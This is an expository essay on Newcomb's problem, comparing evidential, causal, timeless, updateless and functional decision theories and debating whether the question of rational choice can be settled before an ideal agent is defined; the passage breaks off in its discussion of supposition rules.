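# Defining an ideal agent to settle a decision problem, and testing the definition against what "rational" means

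## Newcomb's problem and the dispute over whether a definition must come first

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. A decision theory takes a description of a choice, called a decision problem, and gives a verdict on which option to take. The leading theories agree about most everyday choices, such as whether to insure a house. They disagree about a small family of problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice, and people who accept every stated fact of these problems have disagreed about them since 1969. Some argue that the question has no answer until somebody defines the ideal agent whose choice is at issue. Others reply that definitions can be good or bad, and that the way people already use the word "rational" helps to show which definitions are good.

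### The problem and its arithmetic

The best-known problem of the family comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A chooser faces two boxes. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the chooser does now can change the contents. Nozick asks the reader to have enormous confidence in the predictor but gives no number. We will assume that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that the chooser knows this.

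| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Later versions of the problem add conditions to rule out side issues. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a reference website, the transparent box burns up if the chooser leaves it, so nobody else can collect it. The predictor never plays twice with the same person, and it adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the economy for every dollar it uses, so nobody else pays for the winnings.

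Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the chooser takes the act that, treated as evidence, gives the highest expected value. An expected value is an average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, and for EDT the relevant probability is the probability of the payoff given that the chooser performs the act. Most philosophers in 1969 knew this way of calculating from the work of Richard Jeffrey, according to *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press. With a 99% predictor the two values are:

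- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars
- two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and two boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*), so one box is worth more whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

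Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser takes the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice does not affect what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the chooser's probability that the box is full, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two boxes are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever *p* is. This is an instance of the dominance principle, which applies when one act does better than another in every state of the world and the choice has no effect on the state. In that case, a chooser should take the better act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend on the far side can see into it. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, the chooser gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes.

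Both sides calculate correctly, but they get different answers because EDT puts the probability that the box is full at 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if the agent takes both, while CDT uses the same probability for either act. One-boxers argue that people who take one box tend to leave rich, while people who take both tend to leave with 1,000 dollars. Two-boxers accept this but answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky reports their comparison to a powerful being that pays anyone who believes the sky is green, where the belief would be unreasonable even though the money is real.

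EDT also has a problem case. In a variant that Yudkowsky works through, a certain gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, but the gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing suggests that a person has the gene, so it seems to be the wrong choice under EDT. Most people think this is a mistake, because the gum helps whether or not the chewer is a carrier. CDT gives the answer they want here, but those who are one-boxers reject its answer in Newcomb's problem.

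Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposes in the same paper, is the theory that one should choose as if setting the output of the computation one carries out. Here the computation is the chooser's deliberation, which takes in a description of the boxes and produces an act. A predictor that is right 99 times in 100 must have some way of working out the output of that computation, perhaps by running a close copy of it. The same output then appears first in the predictor's forecast and later in the chooser's act, so TDT adds it to the causal diagram as a separate item with arrows to both. To evaluate one-boxing, the chooser supposes that the output is "one box" and follows the arrows to a forecast of one-boxing and a box that is probably full. Supposing "two boxes" leads to a box that is probably empty. If the shared computation accounts for all of the predictor's success, the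 values are once again 990,000 and 11,000 dollars, and the chooser takes one box. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the computation to the gene, so the chooser chews.

### What an agent idealisation is

These theories concern an idealised agent that, unlike a person, does not tire, miscount or forget what it wants. An agent idealisation is a simplified formal model of a chooser that specifies what the chooser can do, what it knows and what counts as choosing well.

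Similarly, astronomers can calculate the Earth's path around the Sun almost exactly by treating the Earth as a point with mass but no width. This model can't explain the tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, since a point has no sides. Astronomers therefore use a model in which the Earth has width, rather than concluding that there are no facts about tides.

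The usual idealisation of an agent is a tree. Each fork is a choice, each branch is an option, and each complete path ends in a payoff. The agent can take any branch at its own forks, and its choice changes nothing earlier on the path. The tree for Newcomb's problem has two forks. At the first, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. At the second, the chooser takes one box or both without knowing what the predictor did. The four resulting paths have the payoffs shown in the table above.

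The tree cannot represent the fact that the predictor is usually right, because this links a branch at the earlier fork to a branch at the later one. A modeller can add the link by hand. With a perfect predictor, for example, the modeller could remove the two paths on which the forecast is wrong. The remaining paths pay 1,000,000 dollars for taking one box and 1,000 for taking two. One-boxing then wins, but only because the modeller chose to compare just those two paths, whereas a two-boxer would have kept all four.

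*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, explains that such models assume the agent is cleanly separate from its environment and acts on it from outside. But a real agent is a physical system inside the world, with parts that other things can change or study. A predictor could learn what the agent will do by studying those parts.

### The exchange of 2018

A short online exchange in 2018 began with a proposal about commitment and turned this point about models into an argument about what a decision theorist is entitled to claim. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who can bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast should do so. CDT supports this too, as Yudkowsky notes, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. A person can bind herself formally by signing a contract or putting up assets as security. According to the proposal,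 an agent in a deterministic world is already bound, in effect, to whatever it is going to do, and a perfect predictor needs no more formal commitment than that. The argument grew out of a critic's objection that this treats the same act both as a free choice and as a settled fact, which no single model of an agent can do without risking contradiction.

1. The usual idealisation treats one-boxing and two-boxing as open branches that come after the predictor's move. The contents of the box therefore cannot depend on which branch the agent takes.
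2. In Newcomb's problem the contents do go together with the choice. A physically possible predictor of this kind only shows that the idealisation breaks down there.
3. So there is no fact about how a rational agent should behave in the problem.
4. This goes too far, comes the answer. The failure of one idealisation does not prevent anybody from making another that covers the case.
5. The critic's side grants this. Somebody can define a new kind of agent, an "X-agent", and there may then be a fact about what X-agents do. But there is no fact about rational agents that outruns the definition. It makes no sense to call CDT or TDT right before somebody has introduced an idealisation from which its verdict can be proved, and readers must also find the idealisation a good one.
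6. The other side replies that some facts about what a word should mean hold before anyone defines it formally. One tests a definition by asking whether it suits the role the word has in the story, and the test draws on facts from outside the definition.
7. The classical models also throw away data that an agent could have. In Newcomb's problem this amounts to discarding part of the problem statement, an odd thing for a good definition of an agent to do. Open-source game theory, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code, needs nothing fundamentally new to keep such data in.
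8. The rejoinder is that people who try to carry out the test find that the ordinary understanding of rationality matches no single precise concept. Some will find it correct to call one-boxing rational and some will not.

Steps 1 and 2 are right about the tree and undisputed in the reply. Step 3 follows only if "rational agent" means just the agent in the tree, which the other side denies. The parallel with astronomy partly supports each side. It supports step 4, because a model that fails for tides is a reason to find a better model. But a tide gauge can show whether the better model works, and Newcomb's problem has no comparable test. Comparing winnings can't settle the dispute, since two-boxers already know that one-boxers get the money. Yudkowsky similarly observes that physicists who argue over a surprising experiment share a framework, while causal and evidential theorists have offered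 different mathematical frameworks for what a rational decision is.

If readers have to find an idealisation good, as in step 5, they need some standard for judging it. That standard cannot come from the idealisation, because any definition would pass a test based on itself. The demand for a definition thus rests on something like the pre-formal facts of step 6. The remaining dispute is over how much those facts can settle. They might only rule out absurd definitions, such as one on which a rational agent burns its own money for no reason, or they might narrow the field to a single definition. The critic objects to people who take the second possibility for granted. On this view, claims for the newer theories sound exciting because they suggest that somebody has discovered the right answer for a notion of rationality that everyone already had, and they would attract far less notice if they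 were presented as one way to decide, given certain assumptions.

Step 7 is stronger against the tree than against CDT, because a causal decision theorist can take the predictor's record fully into account. If she expects to take both boxes, the record gives her a reason to set *p* very low and to expect an empty box. But a low *p* does not change the 1,000 dollars she gains by taking both boxes, so she denies that the record bears on the choice. To show that she is wrong, a one-boxer needs to argue that the record should affect the choice, and its presence in the problem statement is not enough to show that.

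The rejoinder in step 8 also included the idea that a person who took both boxes could not have taken one, so advice to take one box would really mean that she should have been a different sort of person. But when the predictor errs once in 100 times, the prediction alone does not make the other choice impossible. Determinism might, but it would do the same to every choice, including the choice to insure a house, and people still find it useful to ask whether that was wise.

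### Several meanings of "better"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay by a supporter of the definition-first view, gives the fullest version of the rejoinder. It starts from the natural thought that one decision theory is better than another if its recommendations lead to better outcomes. This is clear enough for ordinary choices, but for Newcomb's problem the essay distinguishes eight questions it could mean, and their answers differ. One question is which theory's recommendation would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The forecast would no longer have to match the act, and taking two boxes would bring in 1,000 dollars more, so CDT wins. Another question is which actual agents do better, those who more often choose as EDT recommends or those who more often choose as CDT recommends. With the 99% predictor, the comparison is 990,000 dollars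 against 11,000, so EDT wins.

Other questions on the list place the miracle earlier, when the agent acquires its makeup, or ask what a programmer should write to produce an agent that does well. A predictor who examines the agent after that point will find a one-boxer or a two-boxer, so these questions also seem to favour one-boxing. Still others concern which theory an agent adopts or applies, rather than what it does. To separate the theory from the act, *Decision Theory Anti-realism* introduces demons that punish agents for reasoning by a particular theory, whatever they end up doing. The essay concludes that there is nothing left to debate once someone has specified exactly which question they mean.

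The essay gives the example of a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. A "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending something the person cannot do. On this account, Newcomb's problem likewise presents as a free choice something that its own assumptions rule out. One reader answered that a decision theory is for handling the options an agent has, and that floating is the right choice for anyone who can do it. This reply seems fair, but an idealisation still has to specify whether one-boxing is an option, in the relevant sense, for someone whom the predictor has correctly predicted will two-box.

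Another reader doubted that the variety of questions proves much. Before modern chemistry, people had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful for some purpose, and none might have seemed best. Chemists then found concepts far more accurate and useful than any of the old ones. Decision theory could be in a similar position. The comparison is a reason to keep looking for better concepts, although "useful" had a fairly plain meaning in chemistry. Another commenter pointed out that the parallel holds only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions. Much of the debate over decision theories seems to be about what is rational, whatever one is trying to build.

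*Decision Theory Anti-realism* allows that a precise criterion of rationality might be implicit in how competent English speakers use their words, and it does not claim to prove that no correct theory exists. It does say that finding such a criterion would tell us little of significance about the world. This judgement can be challenged, because people use "rational" to advise and criticise one another, and a criterion that explained how they do so would matter to anyone who wanted to give or take such advice.

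What can be proved from a proposed definition of an ideal agent is a separate question from what makes the definition a good one. Suppose that, by definition, an ideal agent takes a dominant act whenever its choice cannot causally affect the state of the world. It follows that an ideal agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a convinced one-boxer can check the proof and accept it. She will still say that nobody should mean this kind of agent by "a rational chooser". The proof does not answer her objection, because theorems can be proved from bad definitions as well as good ones.

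## How to find where the usual model of an agent breaks down

Theorists usually model a chooser as a player in a game tree or as someone picking an act from a table of acts and states. Both models suit ordinary choices, but neither can represent the fact that Newcomb's predictor is usually right. To repair them, we first have to find the assumption that keeps them from representing it.

### The tree, the table and the assumption they share

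A player in a game tree can take any branch at her own fork or choose among them at random, for example by taking one box with probability 3/4 and both with probability 1/4. If she cannot see an earlier move, she must use the same probabilities whatever that move was. The chooser in Newcomb's problem cannot see the forecast, so in the tree she is as likely to take one box after a forecast of two-boxing as after one of one-boxing.

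The statistician Leonard Savage set out the table in 1954. Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world, and each cell gives the consequence of that act in that state. The agent assigns each state one probability and uses these probabilities to average along each row. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The probability that the egg is rotten is the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on what the cook does.

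Both models therefore require that the state not depend on the act. Suppose a student who is deciding whether to revise for an exam labels the columns "pass" and "fail". Revising takes an evening in either column, so not revising comes out better in both, and the dominance principle seems to imply that the student should not revise. But these columns are unsuitable because revising makes a pass more likely. The student can replace them with columns that revising does not affect: "passes either way", "passes only with revision" and "fails either way". Revising is better in the middle column, so not revising no longer dominates.

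In Newcomb's problem, the same remedy produces two tables. One has columns for a full box and an empty box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. The other has columns for a correct forecast and a wrong one.

| | Forecast right (0.99) | Forecast wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

In this table, neither act is better in both columns, and taking one box has an expected value of 990,000 dollars, against 11,000 for taking both. Each column has the same probability whichever act the chooser takes, because the predictor is equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal (2026) makes this an explicit condition in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a statistician's defence of two-boxing, and adds that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change that probability. A causal theorist will still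 reject the table, because the act helps determine which column is true. If the box is already full, taking only that box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

The two tables rely on different kinds of independence. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent will perform the act does not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no effect on it. The condition of the cook's egg is independent in both senses. Whether the opaque box is full is only causally independent of the choice, and whether the forecast is right is only probabilistically independent of it.

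Choosing different columns would not avoid the difficulty. If the act cannot affect the columns, and each column fixes what each act would pay, then each column must specify whether the box is full. But the box is more likely to be full if the agent one-boxes, so the columns' probabilities change with the act. The usual model breaks down here because it gives each column only one probability.

According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Richard Jeffrey removed the restriction by adding a second table, which gives the probability of each state for each act. A modeller can then enter 0.99 for a full box in the row for one-boxing and 0.01 in the row for two-boxing. These numbers include the predictor's record in the model, but a causal theorist denies that the agent should use them to compare the acts.

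### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the disagreement to two ways of splitting a single probability. Benford had worked with Newcomb, and recalls that Newcomb himself would have taken one box. The analysis uses two variables: *y* is the player's choice and *g* is the predictor's forecast. Their joint probability, P(*y*, *g*), is the probability of each combination of a choice and a forecast. The laws of probability allow anyone to write it in either of these ways:

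- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*)
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*)

Here P(*g* | *y*) is the probability of a forecast given the choice, and P(*y* | *g*) is the probability of a choice given the forecast. Both equations hold for any two variables. Wolpert and Benford describe two imaginary players who disagree about which of the factors the player controls.

Fearful thinks that the predictor's skill fixes P(*g* | *y*) and that the player sets P(*y*). Let *s* be the probability of taking one box. With a 99% predictor, the player can expect 990,000*s* + 11,000(1 − *s*) dollars. This is greatest when *s* is 1, so Fearful takes one box.

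Realist thinks that the predictor has already set P(*g*). She does not know the forecast and is free to choose, so she assumes she can set P(*y* | *g*) to the same value whichever forecast was made. If *p* is the probability of a forecast of one-boxing and *s* is the probability that she one-boxes, she can expect 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *s*) dollars. This is greatest when *s* is 0, whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. Her assumption about P(*y* | *g*) is the one in the game tree.

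An example with 1,000 players shows that the two assumptions cannot both hold. Each player is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor predicts 99% of each group correctly.

| | Forecast of one box | Forecast of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 495 people | 5 people |
| Take both boxes | 5 people | 495 people |

The predictor expects 500 people to take one box, and 495 of them do. It expects another 500 to take both, and only 5 of them take one. The probability of one-boxing is therefore 0.99 when the predictor forecasts one-boxing and 0.01 when it forecasts two-boxing, but Realist needs these probabilities to be equal.

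The same calculation works for any accuracy *a* and any *s*. After a forecast of one-boxing, the probability that the player takes one box is *as* / [*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)]. After a forecast of two-boxing, it is (1 − *a*)*s* / [(1 − *a*)*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)]. Setting these equal and multiplying out gives:

*s*(1 − *s*)(2*a* − 1) = 0

So the choice is independent of the forecast only if *a* is 1/2, *s* is 0 or *s* is 1. Wolpert and Benford consider predictors that do better than chance, which rules out the first case. The other two cases are a player who is certain to take one box and a player who is certain to take both. Neither player's choice varies, so it cannot vary with the forecast. Wolpert and Benford note that the one-boxer does better than the two-boxer.

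A longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, considers ways of merging the two games. If the player sets P(*y*) and the predictor sets P(*g*), the result is Realist's game again. If the player sets P(*y* | *g*) and the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), most pairs of settings contradict each other. For example, if the player could choose to take both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, no predictor could be perfect, so the player would be able to lower the predictor's accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until somebody specifies which game it describes, and that it then has a unique correct answer.

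### Is the problem only underspecified?

Causal theorists can answer that the story already specifies the game. The predictor fills the boxes before the choice, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. Neal also stipulates that the chooser then has plenty of time to think, so her thinking comes too late to affect the forecast. In conventional game theory, as Wolpert and Benford themselves note, Fearful's model would need the chooser to move first and the predictor to observe her move, but in the story the predictor moves first.

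Wolpert and Benford see the lack of a time variable as a merit of their analysis. Their mathematics is the same if the predictor makes its "forecast" after the choice, or just watches the chooser. To a causal theorist, this suggests that the analysis leaves something out, because CDT's verdict depends on the order of events. If the predictor watches the choice and then fills the box, the choice affects the contents, and CDT recommends taking one box, whereas it recommends taking two if the box is filled before the choice.

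One-boxers can answer that the story also specifies the predictor's accuracy, which Realist's model leaves out. If the choice were independent of the forecast, the predictor's success rates with one-boxers and with two-boxers would add up to exactly 1. If the two rates were equal, each would be 50%, no better than a coin toss. Neal, though a two-boxer, agrees that treating the choice as independent of the forecast leaves out the defining feature of the problem.

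But a two-boxer does not need Realist's model. She can accept the whole table of 1,000 people. Half of the boxes in it are full, so she can give a full box a probability of 1/2. Taking one box is then worth 500,000 dollars and taking both is worth 501,000. Neal cites the philosopher David Lewis for the point that in CDT, the agent weighs the states by their probabilities before taking account of which act she performs. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist can therefore agree about the whole joint probability and still disagree about what to do. Wolpert and Benford show only that Realist has misdescribed a good predictor, not that the two sides are playing different games.

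Some versions of Newcomb's problem are underspecified. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi questioned what "highly accurate" means. In the argument as Neal reports it, 990 of 1,000 players take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing every time. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every two-boxer. The opaque box is always full, so even EDT recommends taking both. Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that the natural reading makes the predictor equally accurate for both groups, because accuracy within each group measures its skill and does not depend on how many people make each choice.

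Another gap concerns what the chooser knows about herself. In one of Neal's examples, half of the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee how anyone's random choice will turn out. It forecasts each player's likelier act, and so correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. A player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. The predictor can therefore be 80% accurate across all the players while Realist's independence holds for each of them.

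A similar problem affects *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), which describes an oracle called Cassandra who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant a single question, whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that this contestant knows how her fellow students choose, so she can deduce that the box is empty before she decides. Both EDT and CDT then recommend taking both boxes. These cases show why Neal requires that nothing the chooser knows about herself should alter the predictor's accuracy. With that requirement, the two theories again give different recommendations.

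Another proposal, from Reuben Stern, is that the story does not specify what kind of event a choice is (discussed in Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*). The important idea is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a model with one equation for each variable, the modeller deletes the equation for the act and writes a fixed value in its place (Sjölander 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*).

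EDT recommends two-boxing if choosing is an intervention, because the predictor cannot foresee an intervention, and one-boxing if it is not. Gallow accepts this but points out that CDT recommends two-boxing in either case. Evidential theorists who settled whether choosing is an intervention would learn what to do, but not whether their theory is right.

Sjölander sees a different omission. Theorists often write that one theory outperforms another, or gets a case right, without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Adding detail to the story of the boxes cannot supply that definition.

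### Is it a decision problem at all?

Jeffrey, whose method of calculation EDT uses, came to the more drastic conclusion that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem. According to *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005), he thought in 1983 that the problem might show that Bayesianism fails, Bayesianism being the view that rational belief and choice follow the rules of probability and expected value. By 2004 he had stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem, and he compared such problems to the staircase in M. C. Escher's print, which seems to keep climbing and yet return to its starting point.

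*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) gives Jeffrey's reason for denying that they are: the agents have so much evidence about how their acts correlate with states of the world. In his online chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey says that in Newcomb problems a person sees her acts as mere symptoms of conditions that she would promote or prevent if she could. Somebody who takes one box because it is a symptom of a full box is not using the act to fill the box. It is natural to say that she is finding out what sort of person she is, and has no decision left to make about the million.

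One reply is that deliberation also produces evidence. When the chooser decides to take both boxes, her intention is better evidence of what she will do than anything she knew about herself beforehand. Until then, she can treat either act as open. Neal makes the related point that a person can reconsider in the ordinary sense, and reach a new conclusion, whether or not determinism is true.

Viger and colleagues think a choice can be a decision even though it is tied to how the agent already is. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. Similarly, a rational decision extends over time and has to fit the person's other states of mind, which links the final act to the person the predictor examined. Neal objects that people sometimes abandon their earlier views.

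Jeffrey's reason is also less convincing when the predictor is weaker. Gallow gives a version in which the predictor is right 60% of the time, and EDT and CDT still conflict. A chooser who knows that 40% of the predictions are wrong has little reason to think that the choice isn't hers. Gallow also mentions the Calvinist, for whom resisting a temptation is evidence that God has already chosen her for heaven. She cannot change God's choice, but it would be strange to deny that she decides whether to resist.

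A stricter view limits what an agent can believe about her own choice. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, uses a principle that forbids certain circles in reasoning about choice to derive rules about predicting one's own choices that Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had proposed. On a strong version of such a rule, a person cannot assign a probability to an act while she is still deciding whether to perform it. The *s* in Wolpert and Benford's argument would then belong to an onlooker. Their proof would still hold, but it would be about what an onlooker can believe, and the chooser would still need advice.

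José Luis Bermúdez accepts that people face choices like the Calvinist's but denies that these choices are Newcomb problems. He argues that a realistic chooser will have gathered all the readily available information about the forecast before she acts, so she will learn nothing more about it from her act, and EDT will agree with CDT. Neal replies by designing a predictor that sorts people into categories and forecasts whichever act has been more common in each. EDT and CDT conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%, so a modest statistical pattern could be enough to produce a conflict, provided that the chooser cannot tell which act is more common in her own category.

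### A procedure for diagnosis

A theorist can look for the fault in a model in three steps.

The first step is to list the problem's stipulations, because writers use the name "Newcomb's problem" for different problems. Neal's list for it has thirteen entries, including some that writers seldom state, such as the time allowed for thought. In the volume that Gallow reviews, James Joyce gives five conditions, while Bermúdez requires only that evidential and causal decision theory disagree. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the chooser should regard her act as causing the earlier forecast, which Joyce's conditions exclude.

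**2. Find the stipulation that the model cannot express.** The test is to change one stipulation at a time and see whether the model has to change too. Realist's model stays the same when the predictor's accuracy falls from 99% to 50%, so it does not include the accuracy. Fearful's model does not include the order of events, because it stays the same even if the predictor acts after the choice.

| Stipulation | Fearful's model | Realist's model |
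|---|---|---|
| The forecast comes before the choice | Missing | Present |
| The predictor is right 99% of the time for either choice | Present | Missing |
| The chooser does not know the forecast | Present | Present |

Checking the model is better than checking the verdict. A causal theorist who accepts the table of 1,000 people has to rewrite it when the predictor's accuracy changes, even though she takes both boxes every time.

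**3. The repair may already contain the answer.** *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) describes decision problems as short computer programs. Its version of Newcomb's problem has prizes of 1 dollar and 10 dollars, and one line of the program requires the prediction to equal the choice, which has the same effect as cutting the tree down to the two paths with a correct forecast. One-boxing then yields 10 dollars and two-boxing yields 1, but a two-boxer will object that this comparison lets the contents of the box change with the act. A program that held the contents fixed while comparing the acts would favor two-boxing just as directly, and a one-boxer would object to the line that fixed them.

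A line between what may vary with the act and what may not is more credible if it also gives good answers in other problems. In the gum problem, comparing acts by the cases in which people perform them gives the wrong answer, while holding the gene fixed gives the answer most people want. But if the predictor watches the choice and fills the box afterwards, a chooser who holds the contents fixed would take both boxes and lose a million dollars. The modeller therefore has to say where the line falls and give a reason that does not appeal to the preferred verdict.

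## What a new definition of an ideal agent has to fix

The main rival definitions of an ideal agent share one formula, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adapt from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) · U(*o*), summed over every possible outcome *o*

Here *a* is an act and *x* is what the agent has observed so far. U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, a number that measures how much the agent values it. P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of *o*, supposing that the agent performs *a* after observing *x*. The agent computes this sum for each act and performs the one with the highest total.

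A definition built on this formula has to specify four things. The first is whether *a* stands for an act, a policy (a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make) or a whole program. The second is a supposition rule for working out what would be true if the agent chose a given option. The third is a problem class, the set of decision problems over which the definition should hold. The fourth is a measure of success in those problems.

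### Acts, policies and programs

The formula starts from a list of options, but a physical chooser does not come with one. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the wiring and surroundings of a robot in front of Newcomb's boxes lead to one movement of its arm, and a full description of the wiring would not list any other movement it could have made. A designer adds the list of options because a machine that compares imagined alternatives can be good at getting what the designer wants.

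The designer then has to decide what to imagine as different, and the robot's wiring gives her no reason to prefer one choice over another. If she imagines a different movement of the arm and leaves everything before it alone, the forecast stays the same and the robot takes both boxes. If she imagines different wiring, a predictor that has scanned the wiring makes a different forecast, so the robot takes one box. If she imagines a different result for the calculation that the wiring carries out, the forecast also changes, and so does the behaviour of any other machine that does the same calculation, even one that has never had contact with the robot.

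*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) takes the list of options as given, but it describes a case that shows how hard it can be to write one. Researchers ran a program that was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. The program instead used the tracks on its own circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which few people would have listed as an option.

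Most decision theorists evaluate acts, as does most everyday advice, and an act is all a person can still choose at the moment of choice. But in some problems, agents who pick the best act after each observation predictably do worse than agents who keep to a plan. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the chooser can see into both boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if it forecasts that she would take only that box on seeing it full. If she sees it full, taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 dollars and taking only the second pays 1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both favour taking both. A predictor can foresee this, so people who choose this way usually find the second box empty.

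The comparison changes if the chooser evaluates policies before she looks. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, the four policies have these values:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent considers plans that assign an action to each possible observation. She picks the plan that is best as judged from before she observes anything, and then takes the action it assigns to what she observes. Here she would leave the 1,000 dollars behind, even when she can see the million.

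Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he believes that she will pay him 1,000 dollars on arrival. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying. The payoffs have the same structure as those of the transparent boxes, yet many people who would take both boxes think the traveller should pay. They may think so partly for moral reasons, since the driver has saved her life.

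Wei Dai proposed UDT, and his *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates it with a coin toss. An agent has 100 dollars. If the coin lands heads, a predictor asks for the money. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her 10,000 dollars, provided it forecasts that she would have paid after heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay ends up with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050. An agent who would refuse keeps her 100 dollars either way. Paying is the better policy, but an agent who has seen heads would be giving up 100 dollars knowing that she will not get the 10,000.

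In Dai's first version, the agent chooses an output only for the input she has received, without first updating her probabilities on that input. This can fail when several copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and they win only if one presses button A and the other presses B. Neither copy can tell which button is better without knowing what the other will do. If each chooses a whole policy by the same method, both can settle on "A in room 1, B in room 2". Dai later revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy.

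A definition that uses policies has to limit what they can respond to. Suppose two players can each respond to the other's whole policy, and each player has a policy for every way of assigning "cooperate" or "defect" to the other's policies. If the second player has *n* policies, the first has 2ⁿ, which is always more than *n*. But by the same argument the second player has more policies than the first, and both can't be true.

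A third possibility is to evaluate programs. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took this course in the 1990s with their definition of bounded optimality. They start from a particular machine *M* and the set of programs it can run:

best program = the program *l* that *M* can run for which V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is highest

V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the value of the behaviour produced by running *l* on *M* in the environments *E*. Calculation time affects this value because the world keeps changing while the machine works. A chess program that needs an hour to find the best move will lose on the clock to one that finds a good move in a minute, so on a slow machine the second program is better. This standard is possible to meet, whereas the agent in the usual theories does every calculation instantly and without using any resources.

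The drawback is that the standard applies to whoever picks the program. It doesn't help an agent that is already running a poor program, unless that program allows for a change. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing program is best by this standard if the predictor examines the program after the designer has installed it. Even a causal theorist choosing for the designer would pick it.

Programs and policies give different results only if something depends on how the agent reaches its decision. If all that matters is what the agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances, two programs with the same policy are equally good. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat because some acts take more calculation than others. A model that treats the act as a single event with no internal steps may be unable to represent this heat.

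### The supposition rule

Even when the options are settled, people can fill in P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) in different ways. James Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will rank acts by a sum like the one above, but his theorem does not determine the supposition rule. Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT, CDT and their own theory as three ways to specify it.

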